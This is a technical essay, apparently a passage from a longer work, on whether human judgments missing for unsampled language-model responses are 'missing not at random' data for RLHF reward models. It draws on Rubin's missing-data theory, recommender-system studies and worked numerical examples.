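# Unsampled language model responses as missing-not-at-random data for reward models

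## Preference data, reward models and the kinds of missing data

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its output. People compare responses that a language model has generated. A second model, the reward model, learns from those comparisons to give any response a numerical score, and the language model is then trained to produce responses that score highly. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) traces the method's origin to problems that are hard to specify. Nobody can write a formula for a good answer, but most people can tell which of two answers is better.

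Preference comparisons cover a tiny fraction of what a language model could write. If no model generated a response during collection, there is no judgment of it, but the reward model will still score it, and later training may rely on that score. Statisticians classify missing data by why it is missing, and data "missing not at random" is the hardest kind to handle. Ratings in recommender systems are a familiar example, since people mostly rate films and products they chose.

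### From a prompt to a trained policy

Collection starts with a prompt, x. A researcher, a hired writer or an ordinary user may write it, and that person may or may not later judge the answers. Lambert writes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of the same textbook, that it is unsettled whether one person should do both. The concern is sycophancy, in which answers are preferred because they agree with whoever wrote the prompt.

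A language model then generates two or more responses. It builds each response, y, from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one at random according to those probabilities, and appends it. The probability of the whole response, π(y|x), is the product of the picked tokens' probabilities. A language model viewed as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt is called a policy. The policy that generates the responses is often an earlier version of the model being trained, because developers find that comparisons of responses from a closely related model work better than comparisons pooled from unrelated models.

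The two responses need not come from the same source, though. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) is a survey for statisticians with the same main title as Lambert's book. It includes an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many models, in which the prompt asks who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL's response is just the name Jacob Zuma. GPT-4's response names Cyril Ramaphosa as president as of the model's last update and recommends checking a current source.

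A rater reads two responses and says which is better. Some interfaces offer a five-point scale with a tie in the middle. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale, which rules out ties, but the developers still reduced each answer to a single bit before training on it. That bit records only that the rater preferred the "chosen" response to the other one, and both may be wrong. Judgments are also expensive. Developers commonly buy them from specialist vendors, and Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000, with deliveries over about six weeks, as a smaller one.

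Fitting a reward model to these records requires an assumption about how scores turn into choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. It supposes that every item has a positive strength, and that an item of strength a beats an item of strength b with probability a/(a + b). Writing each strength as e raised to the power of a reward r gives

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

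The sign ≻ means "is preferable to", and σ is the logistic function. Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. A response whose reward is one unit higher than the other's wins about 73% of comparisons, and one whose reward is two units higher wins about 88%. Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt does not change these probabilities, so comparisons can determine differences in reward but not its absolute level.

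The reward model itself is usually a language model whose output layer engineers have replaced with one that produces a single number. Training looks for the parameters θ that make the recorded choices most probable, which means minimising the loss

L(θ) = −Σ log σ(r_θ(x, y⁺) − r_θ(x, y⁻)).

The sum is over the records, where y⁺ is the response the rater preferred and y⁻ is the other. A record adds about 0.31 to the loss when the model scores y⁺ one unit above y⁻, and about 1.31 when it scores y⁺ one unit below.

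That sum includes only the responses in the records. The scores of all other responses follow from features they share with the judged ones. Liu and colleagues give the simplest version, in which the network turns a prompt and response into a list of numbers (4,096 for the model LLaMA 7B) and the reward is a weighted sum of that list. Fitting the weights is then ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the lists for the two responses being compared. Any string, even gibberish, has such a list and therefore gets a score.

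In the last stage the policy trains against the scores. It generates fresh responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm raises the probability of those that score well. The standard objective is to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where E is the average over prompts and over the policy's own responses, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy π has moved from a reference policy π_ref, typically the model as it stood before this stage. The constant τ sets the price of moving. Liu and colleagues explain the penalty as a guard against a policy that exploits weaknesses of the reward model. People judge none of the responses in this loop.

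### The complete table of judgments

A complete record of human preference would have one table for each combination of prompt and rater. Each table has a row and a column for every possible response, and the cell in row y and column y′ holds the judgment the rater would give if they compared y with y′.

*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) describes preference data in the notation of causal inference. In a medical example, a patient has two potential outcomes, one with a treatment and one without, and the doctor sees only the outcome of the option the patient received. In preference data, the treatment is the prompt x and the pair of texts y and y′. Each rater has a potential outcome L(x; y, y′) for every pair they could have seen, but the dataset contains L only for the pairs they did see.

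Almost all of the table is blank. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 strings of exactly 100 tokens, and even more pairs of strings. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that the filled cells often have an entry from only one rater.

The responses that label the table's rows and columns are available even where the judgments are missing, since anyone can type out any string, including one that no model would ever generate, and show it to a rater. The comparison with surveys depends on whether those missing judgments have real values, as missing-data theory assumes. Van Buuren's textbook *Flexible Imputation of Missing Data* gives a case where this assumption fails, that of a patient who has died and so has no quality-of-life score. An uncompared pair of responses fits the assumption better, because the rater would form an opinion on seeing the two texts, and a potential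 outcome requires only that kind of conditional fact.

Missing-data theory also covers things nobody sampled. When a researcher estimates average income from a sample, Van Buuren counts the incomes of everyone outside the sample as missing. He calls such gaps intentional because the data collector planned them, and separates them from refusals and skipped questions, which the collector did not plan.

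### Why a value is missing

Let the indicator O equal 1 where a value is recorded and 0 where it is blank. D_obs denotes all the recorded data, and D_mis denotes the values missing from the blanks. The kinds of missing data differ in what the probability of a blank depends on, and the income question in a household survey can illustrate each kind.

Data are missing completely at random (MCAR) if the probability depends on none of the data:

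P(O = 0 | D_obs, D_mis) = P(O = 0).

If the post loses one questionnaire in ten, regardless of who filled it in, the remaining questionnaires are a smaller random sample. The average income calculated from them is a noisier estimate than before, but no more biased.

Data are missing at random (MAR) if the probability depends only on data that are on record:

P(O = 0 | D_obs, D_mis) = P(O = 0 | D_obs).

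In a survey with income data "missing at random", young people might skip the income question more often than old people, but the survey office knows everyone's age, and among people of the same age, those who skip the question earn neither more nor less than those who answer. The name misleads many readers because the blanks are random only within groups defined by the recorded data, which here are age groups.

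Data are missing not at random (MNAR) if the probability that a value is missing still depends on the unrecorded values after accounting for all the recorded data. For example, people may leave a survey's income question blank because of what they earn. Jabkowski and Piekut (2023), in *Not random and not ignorable*, found evidence of this in the European Social Survey from 2008 to 2018, where refusals were most common among respondents with lower incomes.

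Suppose half of a population earns 20,000 a year and the other half earns 60,000, for an average of 40,000. Everyone in the richer half answers a survey question about income, but only every second person in the poorer half does, so the average of the answers is about 46,700. Suppose also that the poorer half are exactly the people under thirty, that refusals among them are random, and that the survey office has everyone's age on file. The office can then average the answers within each age group, weight the two averages by group size, and recover 40,000. The data are MAR. Without the age column, the same refusals are MNAR, and the office cannot tell from its file that 46,700 is wrong. Whether data are MAR or MNAR therefore depends on both the mechanism that makes them missing and the records available, so two analysts with different files can correctly classify the same refusals differently.

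These distinctions go back to the statistician Donald Rubin. In *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data*, Mohan and Pearl (2019) recount that analysts before 1976 commonly assumed values went missing totally at random, which is convenient but seldom true. In *Inference and Missing Data*, Rubin (1976) looked for the weakest general conditions under which an analyst can ignore the process that causes the gaps and always reach correct inferences. The process is called ignorable when those conditions hold.

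For likelihood methods, the family to which the Bradley–Terry fit belongs, there are two conditions. The data must be MAR, and the parameters φ of the missingness process must be distinct from the parameters θ that the analyst wants, in the sense that fixing one set places no restriction on the other. The reason is a short piece of algebra. The joint probability of the recorded values and the pattern of blanks splits into two factors:

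P(D_obs, O; θ, φ) = P(O | D_obs; φ) × P(D_obs; θ).

The left-hand factor does not contain θ, so the θ that maximises P(D_obs; θ) also maximises the product, and the analyst does not need to model which values are missing. Under MNAR, the probability of the pattern of missing values depends on the unrecorded values, whose distribution depends on θ, so the likelihood no longer factors this way.

Even when missing data are "ignorable", van Buuren warns that the analysis must condition on whatever influences the blanks. In the example above, an analyst who ignores age gets the wrong average even though the data are MAR. The terms have also changed over time. Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013) report in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* that Rubin's paper did not mention MCAR and that later authors have used MAR for two different conditions. "Realised" MAR concerns only the pattern of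 blanks that occurred, and it is enough for comparing parameter values by their likelihood on the data in hand. "Everywhere" MAR covers every pattern that could have occurred, and it is needed for claims about how an estimate would vary over repeated data collections, such as standard errors.

According to Van Buuren, analysts cannot tell from the data whether they are MAR or MNAR, because the information needed to test this is missing. Mohan and Pearl define MAR slightly differently, as independence between variables, and show that this version has consequences an analyst can check, as do some MNAR models. On either view, the analyst still needs to know how the gaps arose, and Rubin urged statisticians to "explicitly consider the process that causes missing data". With a survey, that usually means guessing why people declined to answer. A developer who collects preference data is better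 placed because they ran the program that decided which responses to generate.

### Three ways a response can go unjudged

A likely response can still be missing from a sample. If one draw produces it with probability p, then n independent draws produce it at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n, and it takes 1/p draws on average to get it. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) uses this formula to measure how readily a model reproduces passages of its training text. In one example, the model Pythia 12B completes a passage word for word with probability 16.2%, so a user would need about six attempts on average. A preference record typically holds two responses, and two draws would miss this completion about 70% of the time by chance alone.

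Few responses have a probability anywhere near 16%. A reply of 100 tokens, each with a probability of one half, has a probability of about 10^(−30), and the model may never generate the same text again. For long replies, it therefore makes more sense to consider the probability of a kind of response than of an exact string. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar assume that a text's reward depends only on a limited set of features, such as correctness, tone and length. Under that assumption, an unsampled polite refusal matters little if the data contain another polite refusal in slightly different words.

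Some kinds of response are so improbable that no feasible sample would contain one. If a kind of response has probability 10^(−9), a million draws have about a one in a thousand chance of including an instance. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, point out that when a probability is far below 1/n, the observed frequency in n samples is almost always zero, whether the probability is 10^(−10) or 10^(−20). Their samples were random inputs to a model that always picks its top token, but the same arithmetic applies to random responses to a fixed prompt. When people judge the responses, money limits n long before computing power does.

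Then there are responses whose probability is exactly zero. A language model normally gives every token some probability, however small, but developers often truncate the distribution before drawing from it. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens at each step and sets the rest to zero. Nucleus sampling, or top-p, keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. (Temperature, another common setting, flattens or sharpens the distribution without removing anything from it.)

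Human writers use some of the excluded tokens. Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *The Truncation Blind Spot*, ran human-written fiction, news and encyclopaedia articles through five open models and counted how often the writer's actual next word or word-piece fell outside the cutoff. About 18% of tokens fell outside it with k = 10, and about 8% with either k = 50 or p = 0.9. A response that contains even one token outside the cutoff at its position is unsupported, meaning that the generating process cannot produce it however many samples are drawn. This violates positivity, the statistical condition that everything one wants to learn about has some chance of being observed.

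O is 0 for all these responses, so they look alike in the preference data. Their unrecorded judgments are "missing not at random" if O still depends on those judgments given everything the developer has on record. It remains to determine whether O depends on them in this way, and what the answer means for fitting a reward model and for training a policy against its scores.

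## The argument from recommender systems

A recommender system predicts which films, songs or products a person will like, usually from past ratings. The ratings form a matrix with a row for each user and a column for each item. Most cells are blank because each user rates only a small part of the catalogue. The system predicts a rating for each blank cell and recommends the items with the highest predictions.

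Recommender systems researchers usually describe missing ratings as missing not at random (MNAR). People tend to watch films they expect to enjoy, and they rate films they have watched. A film that someone would give one star is therefore more likely to go unrated than a film they would give five, so whether a rating is recorded depends on the rating itself. *Debiased Recommendation with Noisy Feedback* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) attributes the problem largely to users' freedom to choose what they rate.

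Researchers cannot confirm this from the recorded ratings alone, because the evidence would be in the missing ones. But they can collect some of the missing ratings.

### Ten random songs per listener

*Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (Marlin, Zemel and colleagues, 2012; first presented in 2007) describes a study of ratings on LaunchCast, Yahoo!'s online radio service. Listeners could rate the song that was playing from one to five stars, and their ratings influenced what their station played later. Over three weeks in August and September 2006, 35,786 listeners each rated ten songs that the researchers had picked at random from a set of 1,000. They could first play a thirty-second clip of each song. The main analysis covers 5,400 participants who had already rated at least ten of the 1,000 songs in ordinary use of the service, so the researchers had their ratings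 both of songs they had chosen to rate and of songs picked at random.

Four-star and five-star ratings were many times rarer for the random songs than for the self-chosen ones. Inconsistent answers do not seem to explain this difference, because in about 1,700 cases a participant had rated the same song in both sets, and the two ratings agreed well.

The participants also filled in a questionnaire, in which 64.85% said that how much they like a song affects whether they rate it. About 94% said they "very often" rate songs they love, compared with 78% for songs they hate, 73% for songs they like, and 37% for songs they feel neutral about. By their own account, listeners were less likely to rate songs they felt neutral about than songs they disliked.

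Yet one-star ratings were scarce in the service's database. Marlin and colleagues used 400 participants held out of their prediction experiment to estimate the chance that a rating of each value was in the database. It was 1.4% for one star, 1.1% for two, 2.7% for three, 6.3% for four and 22.5% for five. A five-star rating was about 16 times as likely to be recorded as a one-star rating. The questionnaire asked what people do when they hear a song, whereas these estimates also reflect whether they ever heard it. Much of the difference therefore probably came from the station, which would seldom have played people songs they hated. The researchers were not surprised by the surplus of high ratings, because listeners could steer the station towards their tastes.

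Marlin and colleagues based their case against MAR on the ratings and the questionnaire together. They did not treat the gap between the two sets of ratings as conclusive evidence. MAR data can also produce such a gap if the analysis omits a recorded variable that explains it, as happened in the income survey when the analyst ignored age.

They then tested whether modelling the missingness improves predictions of ratings for random songs. Their basic model grouped listeners by taste and learned from self-chosen ratings, treating the missing ratings as MAR. Its predictions for random songs were off by 1.21 stars on average. Adding the five estimated chances of a rating being on record reduced the error to 0.71 stars. The improvement was much smaller when the model had to learn those chances itself, even with strong hints about their values, because it tended to settle on a solution in which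 almost every missing rating was two stars. Most of the benefit depended on having some ratings of randomly chosen songs.

### Why the average over recorded ratings misleads

Missing low ratings also distort the tests that developers use to compare predictions. Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, illustrate this with a toy matrix of film ratings. One group of users would give every horror film five stars and every romance one star, and another group would do the reverse. Both would give every drama three. Users are more likely to rate the films they like. Developers usually test a set of predictions by averaging its errors over the recorded ratings, a method Schnabel and colleagues call the naive estimator. In their example, the clearly worse of two sets of predictions gets the better score from this method.

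For example, suppose the three genres are equally common, and users record half of their five-star ratings, a quarter of their three-star ratings and one in twenty of their one-star ratings. The average over the whole matrix is 3 stars, but the average of the recorded ratings is about 4.1. Model A predicts every horror and romance rating correctly but gives dramas four stars. Model B gets dramas right but predicts five stars for all horror and romance films for every user, so it would recommend horror to users who hate it. Over the whole matrix, A is off by 0.33 stars on average and B by 1.33. Over the recorded ratings, A is off by 0.31 and B by 0.25, because users rarely record the ratings that B gets wrong. A developer who had only the recorded ratings would choose B.

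Schnabel and colleagues found the same reversal with more realistic data. They took 100,000 ratings from a film website and filled in the missing ratings with a statistical model, so that they could calculate the true error of any predictions. They then revealed about 5% of the completed matrix, with high ratings more likely to appear than low ones. One set of predictions was perfect except that it changed some one-star ratings to fives. Another changed the same number of four-star ratings to fives, which is a milder mistake. The true average errors were 0.102 and 0.026 stars. The naive estimator gave 0.011 and 0.173, which made the worse predictions look better.

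To correct such errors, an analyst needs to know the probability that each rating was recorded. Schnabel and colleagues distinguish two settings by who controls that probability. In the experimental setting, the system controls it. For example, an advertising system decides which user sees which advertisement, and its developers know the probability of each choice because they wrote the program that makes it. In the observational setting, users take part in the selection, as when subscribers to a streaming service pick the films they watch and rate, so the developers have to estimate the probabilities.

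Schnabel and colleagues treat both people's choice of films and a system's choice of advertisements as sources of MNAR data. The system shows the advertisements it predicts a user will be interested in. In both cases, they write, selection depends on "the effect we would like to optimize", such as a star rating or the chance of a click.

### A broad and a narrow use of "missing not at random"

Later work on recommender systems often makes this broad use of MNAR explicit. *Towards Resolving Propensity Contradiction in Offline Recommender Learning* (2019) names the past recommendation policy and users' own selection as two main causes of MNAR ratings. In *Be Causal*, Li, Wang and Xu (2021) call ratings MNAR because whether a rating is missing depends mainly on whether the user was exposed to the item. *Theoretical Modeling of the Iterative Properties of User Discovery* (2020) treats studying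 exposure as equivalent to studying the MNAR problem.

The reasoning behind this use tends to overlook the possibility that the data are MAR. Saito (2019), in *Asymmetric Tri-training for Debiasing Missing-Not-At-Random Explicit Feedback*, considers a system that recommends the same few popular items to everyone. Ratings of those items are then far more likely to be recorded than other ratings, so Saito is correct that the data are not MCAR. But Saito then concludes, from this and from users' self-selection, that most rating data are MNAR. The popular-items example does not support that conclusion by itself, because the data could be MAR if the developers know which items the system was recommending.

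Some authors also use "missing at random" (MAR) for what Rubin's successors call "missing completely at random" (MCAR). According to *Information Theoretic Counterfactual Learning from Missing-Not-At-Random Feedback* (2020), feedback would be MAR if a system displayed items uniformly at random. Under the standard definitions, such feedback is MCAR, which is a special case of MAR. If MAR refers only to uniform selection, all other selection has to be called "missing not at random" (MNAR), even when it depends entirely on recorded facts.

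The word "depend" is also ambiguous. *A Survey on Causal Inference for Recommendation* (2023) describes MAR as essentially the condition that the probability of an outcome being missing does not depend on the outcome's value. A popular film probably gets higher ratings than an obscure one, and its ratings are also more likely to be recorded, so ratings and missingness are correlated across the whole matrix. The correlation might disappear among films of equal popularity. Rubin's definition concerns only the dependence that remains after accounting for the recorded data, whereas the broad use counts the overall correlation.

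Other researchers use the term more narrowly. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Recommendations with Missing-Not-At-Random Rewards* (2025) describes two sources of bias, the system's choice of what to show and the failure to observe a user's response to a displayed item. It applies MNAR to the second. In its example, whether a response is observed depends on the item's position on the page. In *On the Opportunity of Causal Learning in Recommendation Systems*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2022) also distinguish bias from a system that filters out items with low predicted ratings from bias due to users who seldom rate what they dislike. They attribute MNAR ratings to users' choices. If a user has no chance of seeing some items, they classify that as a violation of positivity.

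### The same argument for preference data

In preference data, the policy that generates the responses corresponds to the system that chooses which items to show. The argument for calling the missing judgments MNAR is based on this correspondence.

1. People judge only responses that a policy has generated.
2. The policy's probabilities determine which responses it is likely to generate.
3. Developers have trained the policy towards responses that people like.
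4. So the judged responses are unrepresentative in reward.
5. So the missing judgments are missing not at random.

The factual claims about how developers collect the data are mostly right. *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2024) reports that in practice the initial model generates several responses to a prompt at different temperatures, and the annotator receives two of them, picked at random. Some datasets are exceptions because they include responses by people or by several unrelated models. The selection then depends on more than one policy, but it still limits which responses annotators judge.

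How strongly the policy favours responses people like depends on when developers collect the data. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024), the responses come from a model that has learned to imitate example answers through supervised fine-tuning but has not yet learned from comparisons. Developers choose the example answers for their quality, so the model is already more likely to write something people like than it was before fine-tuning. The tendency should be stronger when developers collect data in rounds, because earlier judgments then shape the policy that generates the next batch. But it is only a tendency, since a policy can still give high probability to a fluent falsehood and low probability to an excellent answer of a kind it has rarely seen.

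The claim that judged responses are unrepresentative in reward is also factual, but it is incomplete unless it specifies which responses they should represent. Judged responses are much better than most strings of the same length, nearly all of which are gibberish. They are on average no better or worse than unsampled responses that the same policy might have generated. Two batches of ten responses drawn from the same policy with the same settings have the same expected reward, and only luck determines which batch people judge. Judged responses are probably worse than those of a later policy that has trained successfully on the judgments. Self-selection skewed ratings upwards in the LaunchCast database, whereas the direction of the skew in preference data depends on which unjudged responses the developer cares about.

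Whether the last step follows depends on the definition of MNAR. In the broad sense common in research on recommender systems, the conclusion follows almost immediately, because a system picked what people would judge and its choices are correlated with quality. Rubin's definition also requires that the chance of a judgment being missing still depends on what the judgment would have been, after accounting for everything the developer has on record. The first four steps don't establish this.

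### What researchers have claimed about preference data

Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026) come close to this argument in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, a survey of ways to use causal inference in building language models. They describe preference data in much the same causal terms as Kobalczyk and van der Schaar. They warn that the process that produces this data is often selective; for example, some responses are more likely than others to reach annotators. They then discuss unobserved confounding, in which something nobody recorded affects both which responses people see and how they judge them. They write that this can be "especially problematic when responses or annotations are missing not at random".

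That sentence describes the harm that can follow if responses or annotations are MNAR, but leaves open whether they are in ordinary preference data. Frauen and colleagues also list whether missing labels are ignorable among the assumptions that causal methods can help developers examine. They recommend research on explicit models of missing data and on sensitivity analysis, which measures how far a conclusion would change if an assumption were false. They do not claim in these passages that judgments of unsampled responses are MNAR.

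Two other papers from 2026 apply missing-data theory to human judgments of AI output but assume that the data are MAR. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026), by a team that includes some of the same researchers, ranks language models from people's comparisons of their answers. For each prompt and each pair of models, an indicator records whether anyone made the comparison. The paper assumes positivity, and it assumes that, given the prompt, whether a comparison took place is independent of which model would have won. The missing data are the comparisons that nobody made, so the paper does not address the other responses that either model could have written.

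The other paper, *Labels or Preferences?* (2026), is about how to spend a fixed budget on human judgments. It considers a developer who chooses which cases to label based on features that are always recorded, including the AI models' own outputs. The missing labels are then MAR by design, however uneven the selection is.

Stronger claims have been made about users who choose whether to react to an answer. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) describes thumbs and star ratings from users of deployed language models as MNAR. In *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) correct for selection bias when they fit reward models to clicks and copied text. These users are much more like LaunchCast listeners than like annotators who judge whatever pair they receive.

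*Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback* (2024) deals more directly with responses that nobody judged. It studies how to estimate the quality of one policy from human preferences that developers collected with another. Earlier methods for evaluating rankings assumed that the older policy affected only the order of the items on a list. Here it also affects which items are on the list, because people can compare only a few of the many possible responses. The paper treats the problem as a difference between two policies, which does not require determining whether the missing judgments are MNAR.

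### A catalogue of songs and a space of responses

Even if the argument succeeds, methods for handling missing ratings may not carry over, because a rating matrix and a response space differ in structure. According to *TDR-CL* (2022), the benchmark dataset from the LaunchCast study covers 15,400 users and 1,000 songs, with 311,704 self-selected ratings and 54,000 ratings of randomly chosen songs. The self-selected ratings fill only about 2% of the matrix, but the average song still has about 312 of them.

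Other cells in this matrix therefore provide information about a blank one. If one listener has not rated a song, hundreds of others have, and the same listener has rated other songs that those people also rated. The model that Schnabel and colleagues use learns from these ratings how popular each item is in general, how generous each user is in general, and a short list of numbers for each user and each item that captures how well the two match. Learning all of these requires items to recur across users.

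The same long response is almost never sampled twice. If a reward model learned a separate score for each response, most scores would be based on a single comparison, and unsampled responses would have no score. A reward model instead scores responses by their features, so its errors on unsampled responses depend heavily on which features it has learned. A table of songs and listeners does not have this problem in the same form.

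The pattern of missing data also differs. Marlin and colleagues chose their 1,000 songs from those that already had at least 500 ratings each, so every song had some ratings. An unsampled response has no judgments from any rater, so its entire row and column are blank in every rater's table of judgments for that prompt.

This also makes it harder to repeat the LaunchCast experiment. With 1,000 songs, the researchers could choose uniformly at random and collect about 54 random ratings for the average song from their 5,400 main participants. This gave them a useful estimate of how these people would rate the whole catalogue. A uniform draw from all strings of 100 tokens would give annotators pages of word fragments. Their judgments would be a fair sample of the complete table, but a developer would learn almost nothing from them about answers that anyone would want from a language model. To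 get readable responses, a developer has to draw them from some policy or ask people to write them, and either choice favours some responses over others. The developer must therefore decide which distribution of responses matters before asking whether the judged ones represent it.

Comparisons also hide a kind of selection that is visible in star ratings. Researchers could see the surplus of fives in the LaunchCast database once they had ratings of randomly selected songs to compare it with. Preference records contain no absolute ratings. If both responses come from the same policy and the interface shows them in random order, the first one should win about half the time, whether the responses are good or bad. Selection can instead show up in how strong the preferences are. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, where one fine-tuned model generated the responses, most pairs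 showed only a weak preference for either response.

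## Whether a missing judgment depends on its own value

The argument from recommender systems concludes that the missing judgments are MNAR. Testing this under Rubin's definition means comparing cases that match on everything recorded. Preference records include the full text of the prompt and the responses, so matching cases have the same text. If the policy is equally likely to generate a particular response whether the rater would like or dislike it, the missing judgment of that response is not MNAR.

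### What a policy uses to draw a response

*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) uses a causal model to describe how a language model samples a response. The aim is to work out what the language model would have written if one word of its answer had been different but the randomness in sampling had been the same. For example, if a model answers that its favourite colour is blue, the researchers can change "blue" to "purple" and see how the sentence would have continued with the same randomness.

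The causal model has two independent inputs, the prompt and the random numbers that a sampler uses to pick each token. In the version that Chatzi and colleagues implement, the sampler adds a random number to the logarithm of each token's probability and picks the token with the highest total. If the random numbers come from a Gumbel distribution, the sampler picks each token with exactly the probability that the network assigned to it. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) also describes each token as a deterministic function of the text so far, the model and the random numbers.

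A whole response is therefore also a fixed function of these inputs. For a given model,

y = g(x, u),

where x is the prompt and u stands for all the random numbers. Chatzi and colleagues store the state of the random number generator at every token so that they can replay the same numbers later. A developer who did this while collecting preference data could regenerate all the responses from the model, the prompts and the stored states. They would not need to know what any rater thought of the results.

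### Why the missing judgments are MAR

As before, L(x; y, y′) is the judgment that a rater would give on comparing y with y′. It equals 1 if they would prefer y and 0 if they would prefer y′. The indicator O is 1 if the policy drew this pair and 0 otherwise. If the policy draws the two responses independently, then

P(O = 1 | x, y, y′, L) = π(y|x) × π(y′|x).

The right-hand side contains the prompt and the two texts, but no judgment. If the policy gives one response a probability of 0.016 and the other 0.004, it draws them in that order with probability 0.000064, whichever of them the rater would prefer. So

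P(O = 1 | x, y, y′, L = 1) = P(O = 1 | x, y, y′, L = 0),

and the missing judgments are MAR. The condition also requires the texts of unjudged pairs, which anyone can type out.

The argument for MNAR relies on developers training policies towards responses that people like. Such training changes π(y|x), often greatly, but the probability of a draw is still a function of the text. The developer may also generate ten responses and send raters the two that an older reward model scores highest. This makes the formula for O more complicated, but it still contains only texts and random numbers.

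Collecting data in rounds makes sampling depend on judgments, because people's judgments in the first round shape the policy that draws responses in the second. But these earlier judgments are recorded, and MAR permits dependence on recorded data. Ding and Li (2017) describe experiments with this kind of dependence in *Causal Inference*, a review of the subject from the perspective of missing data. Researchers assign treatments to patients one after another, and each assignment may depend on the observed outcomes of earlier patients. Ding and Li class these assignments as ignorable because they do not depend on unobserved outcomes.

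Ignorability also requires that the parameters of the missingness process be distinct from those of the reward model. Here the missingness parameters are the policy's weights, which the developer already has. The likelihood factor for which responses the policy drew is therefore a known number for each record and does not affect which reward parameters fit best. A policy shaped by people's judgments does carry some information about what people like, and leaving it out wastes that information but does not bias the fit.

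Random sampling alone would not establish any of this. *Randomization does not imply unconfoundedness* (Sävje, 2021) gives a counterexample in which researchers assign a treatment at random, with a probability of 75% for people it would not help and 50% for people it would. Half the population would benefit, but only 40% of the treated do, so a plain comparison of treated and untreated people gives an effect of 0.4 instead of the true 0.5. The assignment is random, but its probabilities depend on something the analyst cannot see. A policy's draws do not have this problem because their probabilities depend on text, which the analyst can see.

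### What the derivation assumes about raters

The formula for O describes the policy, but the conclusion also requires assumptions about the people who judge. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar state two that apply here. Consistency is the assumption that the recorded judgment is the one the rater would have given for that prompt and pair, L = L(X; Y, Y′), where capital letters stand for the texts the rater actually saw. Unconfoundedness is the assumption that the judgments people would give are independent of which texts they receive:

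L(x; y, y′) ⊥ (X, Y, Y′) for every x, y and y′,

where ⊥ means "is independent of". Ding and Li match the two vocabularies. An unconfounded assignment of treatments generally corresponds to MAR data, and an assignment with unmeasured confounding corresponds to MNAR data.

Consistency is doubtful if a judgment depends on more than the texts. A rater who has just read ten poor answers may approve of a mediocre one that they would have rejected an hour earlier. That cell of the table then has no single judgment unless the cell's label includes the rater's state. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) examines such shifts as an alternative to the usual assumption that disagreement is noise around a fixed preference. It also notes that the available datasets typically contain only prompts, responses and labels, and often lack detailed logs of how tasks reached raters. Outside researchers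 therefore have little data for checking whether the assignment of tasks was unconfounded.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar are more concerned about unconfoundedness, because many datasets come from people who judge answers to their own prompts. In their example, medical experts ask about niche topics, receive responses full of jargon, and like jargon more than other people do. So the people who judge technical responses differ systematically from the people who judge simple ones. A reward model that ignores this would overestimate how much the general public likes jargon.

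This confounding does not make the judgments of unsampled responses MNAR, though. Given an expert's prompt, the policy draws its responses from the prompt and random numbers alone, so which of two possible answers it produces is unrelated to the expert's opinion of them. The confounding affects different blank cells, the judgments that other people would give of the same texts. Records of technical responses are a fair guide only to what people who write technical prompts think of them.

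The derivation fails if the policy has information about the rater that the records lack. Suppose two equally large groups of users ask the same question. One group would approve of a certain bulleted answer 90% of the time and the other 20% of the time, so overall approval would be 55%. Each group has a version of the model tuned to its tastes. The first group's version writes the bulleted answer with probability 0.08 and the second group's with 0.02. The first group therefore supplies four-fifths of the judgments of that answer, and 76% of the recorded judgments are favourable. The prompt and the answer are identical in every record, so reading the text more closely would not remove the error. The developer needs to record which group each rater belongs to, or which version of the model wrote the answer.

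When the same policy generates responses for every rater, people's tastes can influence both the policy and the judgments without causing this problem, because a response being sampled carries no information about which person will read it.

### A hundred possible responses

Most reward models learn to condition on only some features of the text. Whether the data are still MAR for such a model depends on which features it uses.

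In this example, a prompt has exactly 100 possible responses, all in the same tone. Fifty are correct and fifty are incorrect. People approve of each correct response with probability 0.9 and each incorrect one with probability 0.2. (The example uses approvals to keep the arithmetic short, but the same reasoning applies to comparisons.) The policy draws each correct response with probability 0.016 and each incorrect one with probability 0.004, so 80% of its draws are correct.

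The average approval of judged responses is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76. The average over all 100 responses is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55.

One analyst has a model that uses only tone. Since every response has the same tone, the model gives them all the same score. Suppose a rater would approve of 45 of the correct responses and 10 of the incorrect ones. These 55 responses have an average chance of being drawn of 0.0138, compared with 0.0053 for the 45 the rater would reject. The missing judgments are MNAR for this analyst because responses the rater would approve of are about 2.6 times as likely to appear in the data, and the model can't distinguish them from the others.

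A second analyst has a model that uses correctness. Among correct responses, the chance of a draw is 0.016 whether the rater would approve or not, and among incorrect ones it is 0.004 either way. Given correctness, the chance of a draw doesn't depend on the judgment, so the missing judgments are MAR. This analyst estimates approval rates of 0.9 for correct responses and 0.2 for incorrect ones, both of which match the true rates. Averaging them over the 100 responses gives 0.55.

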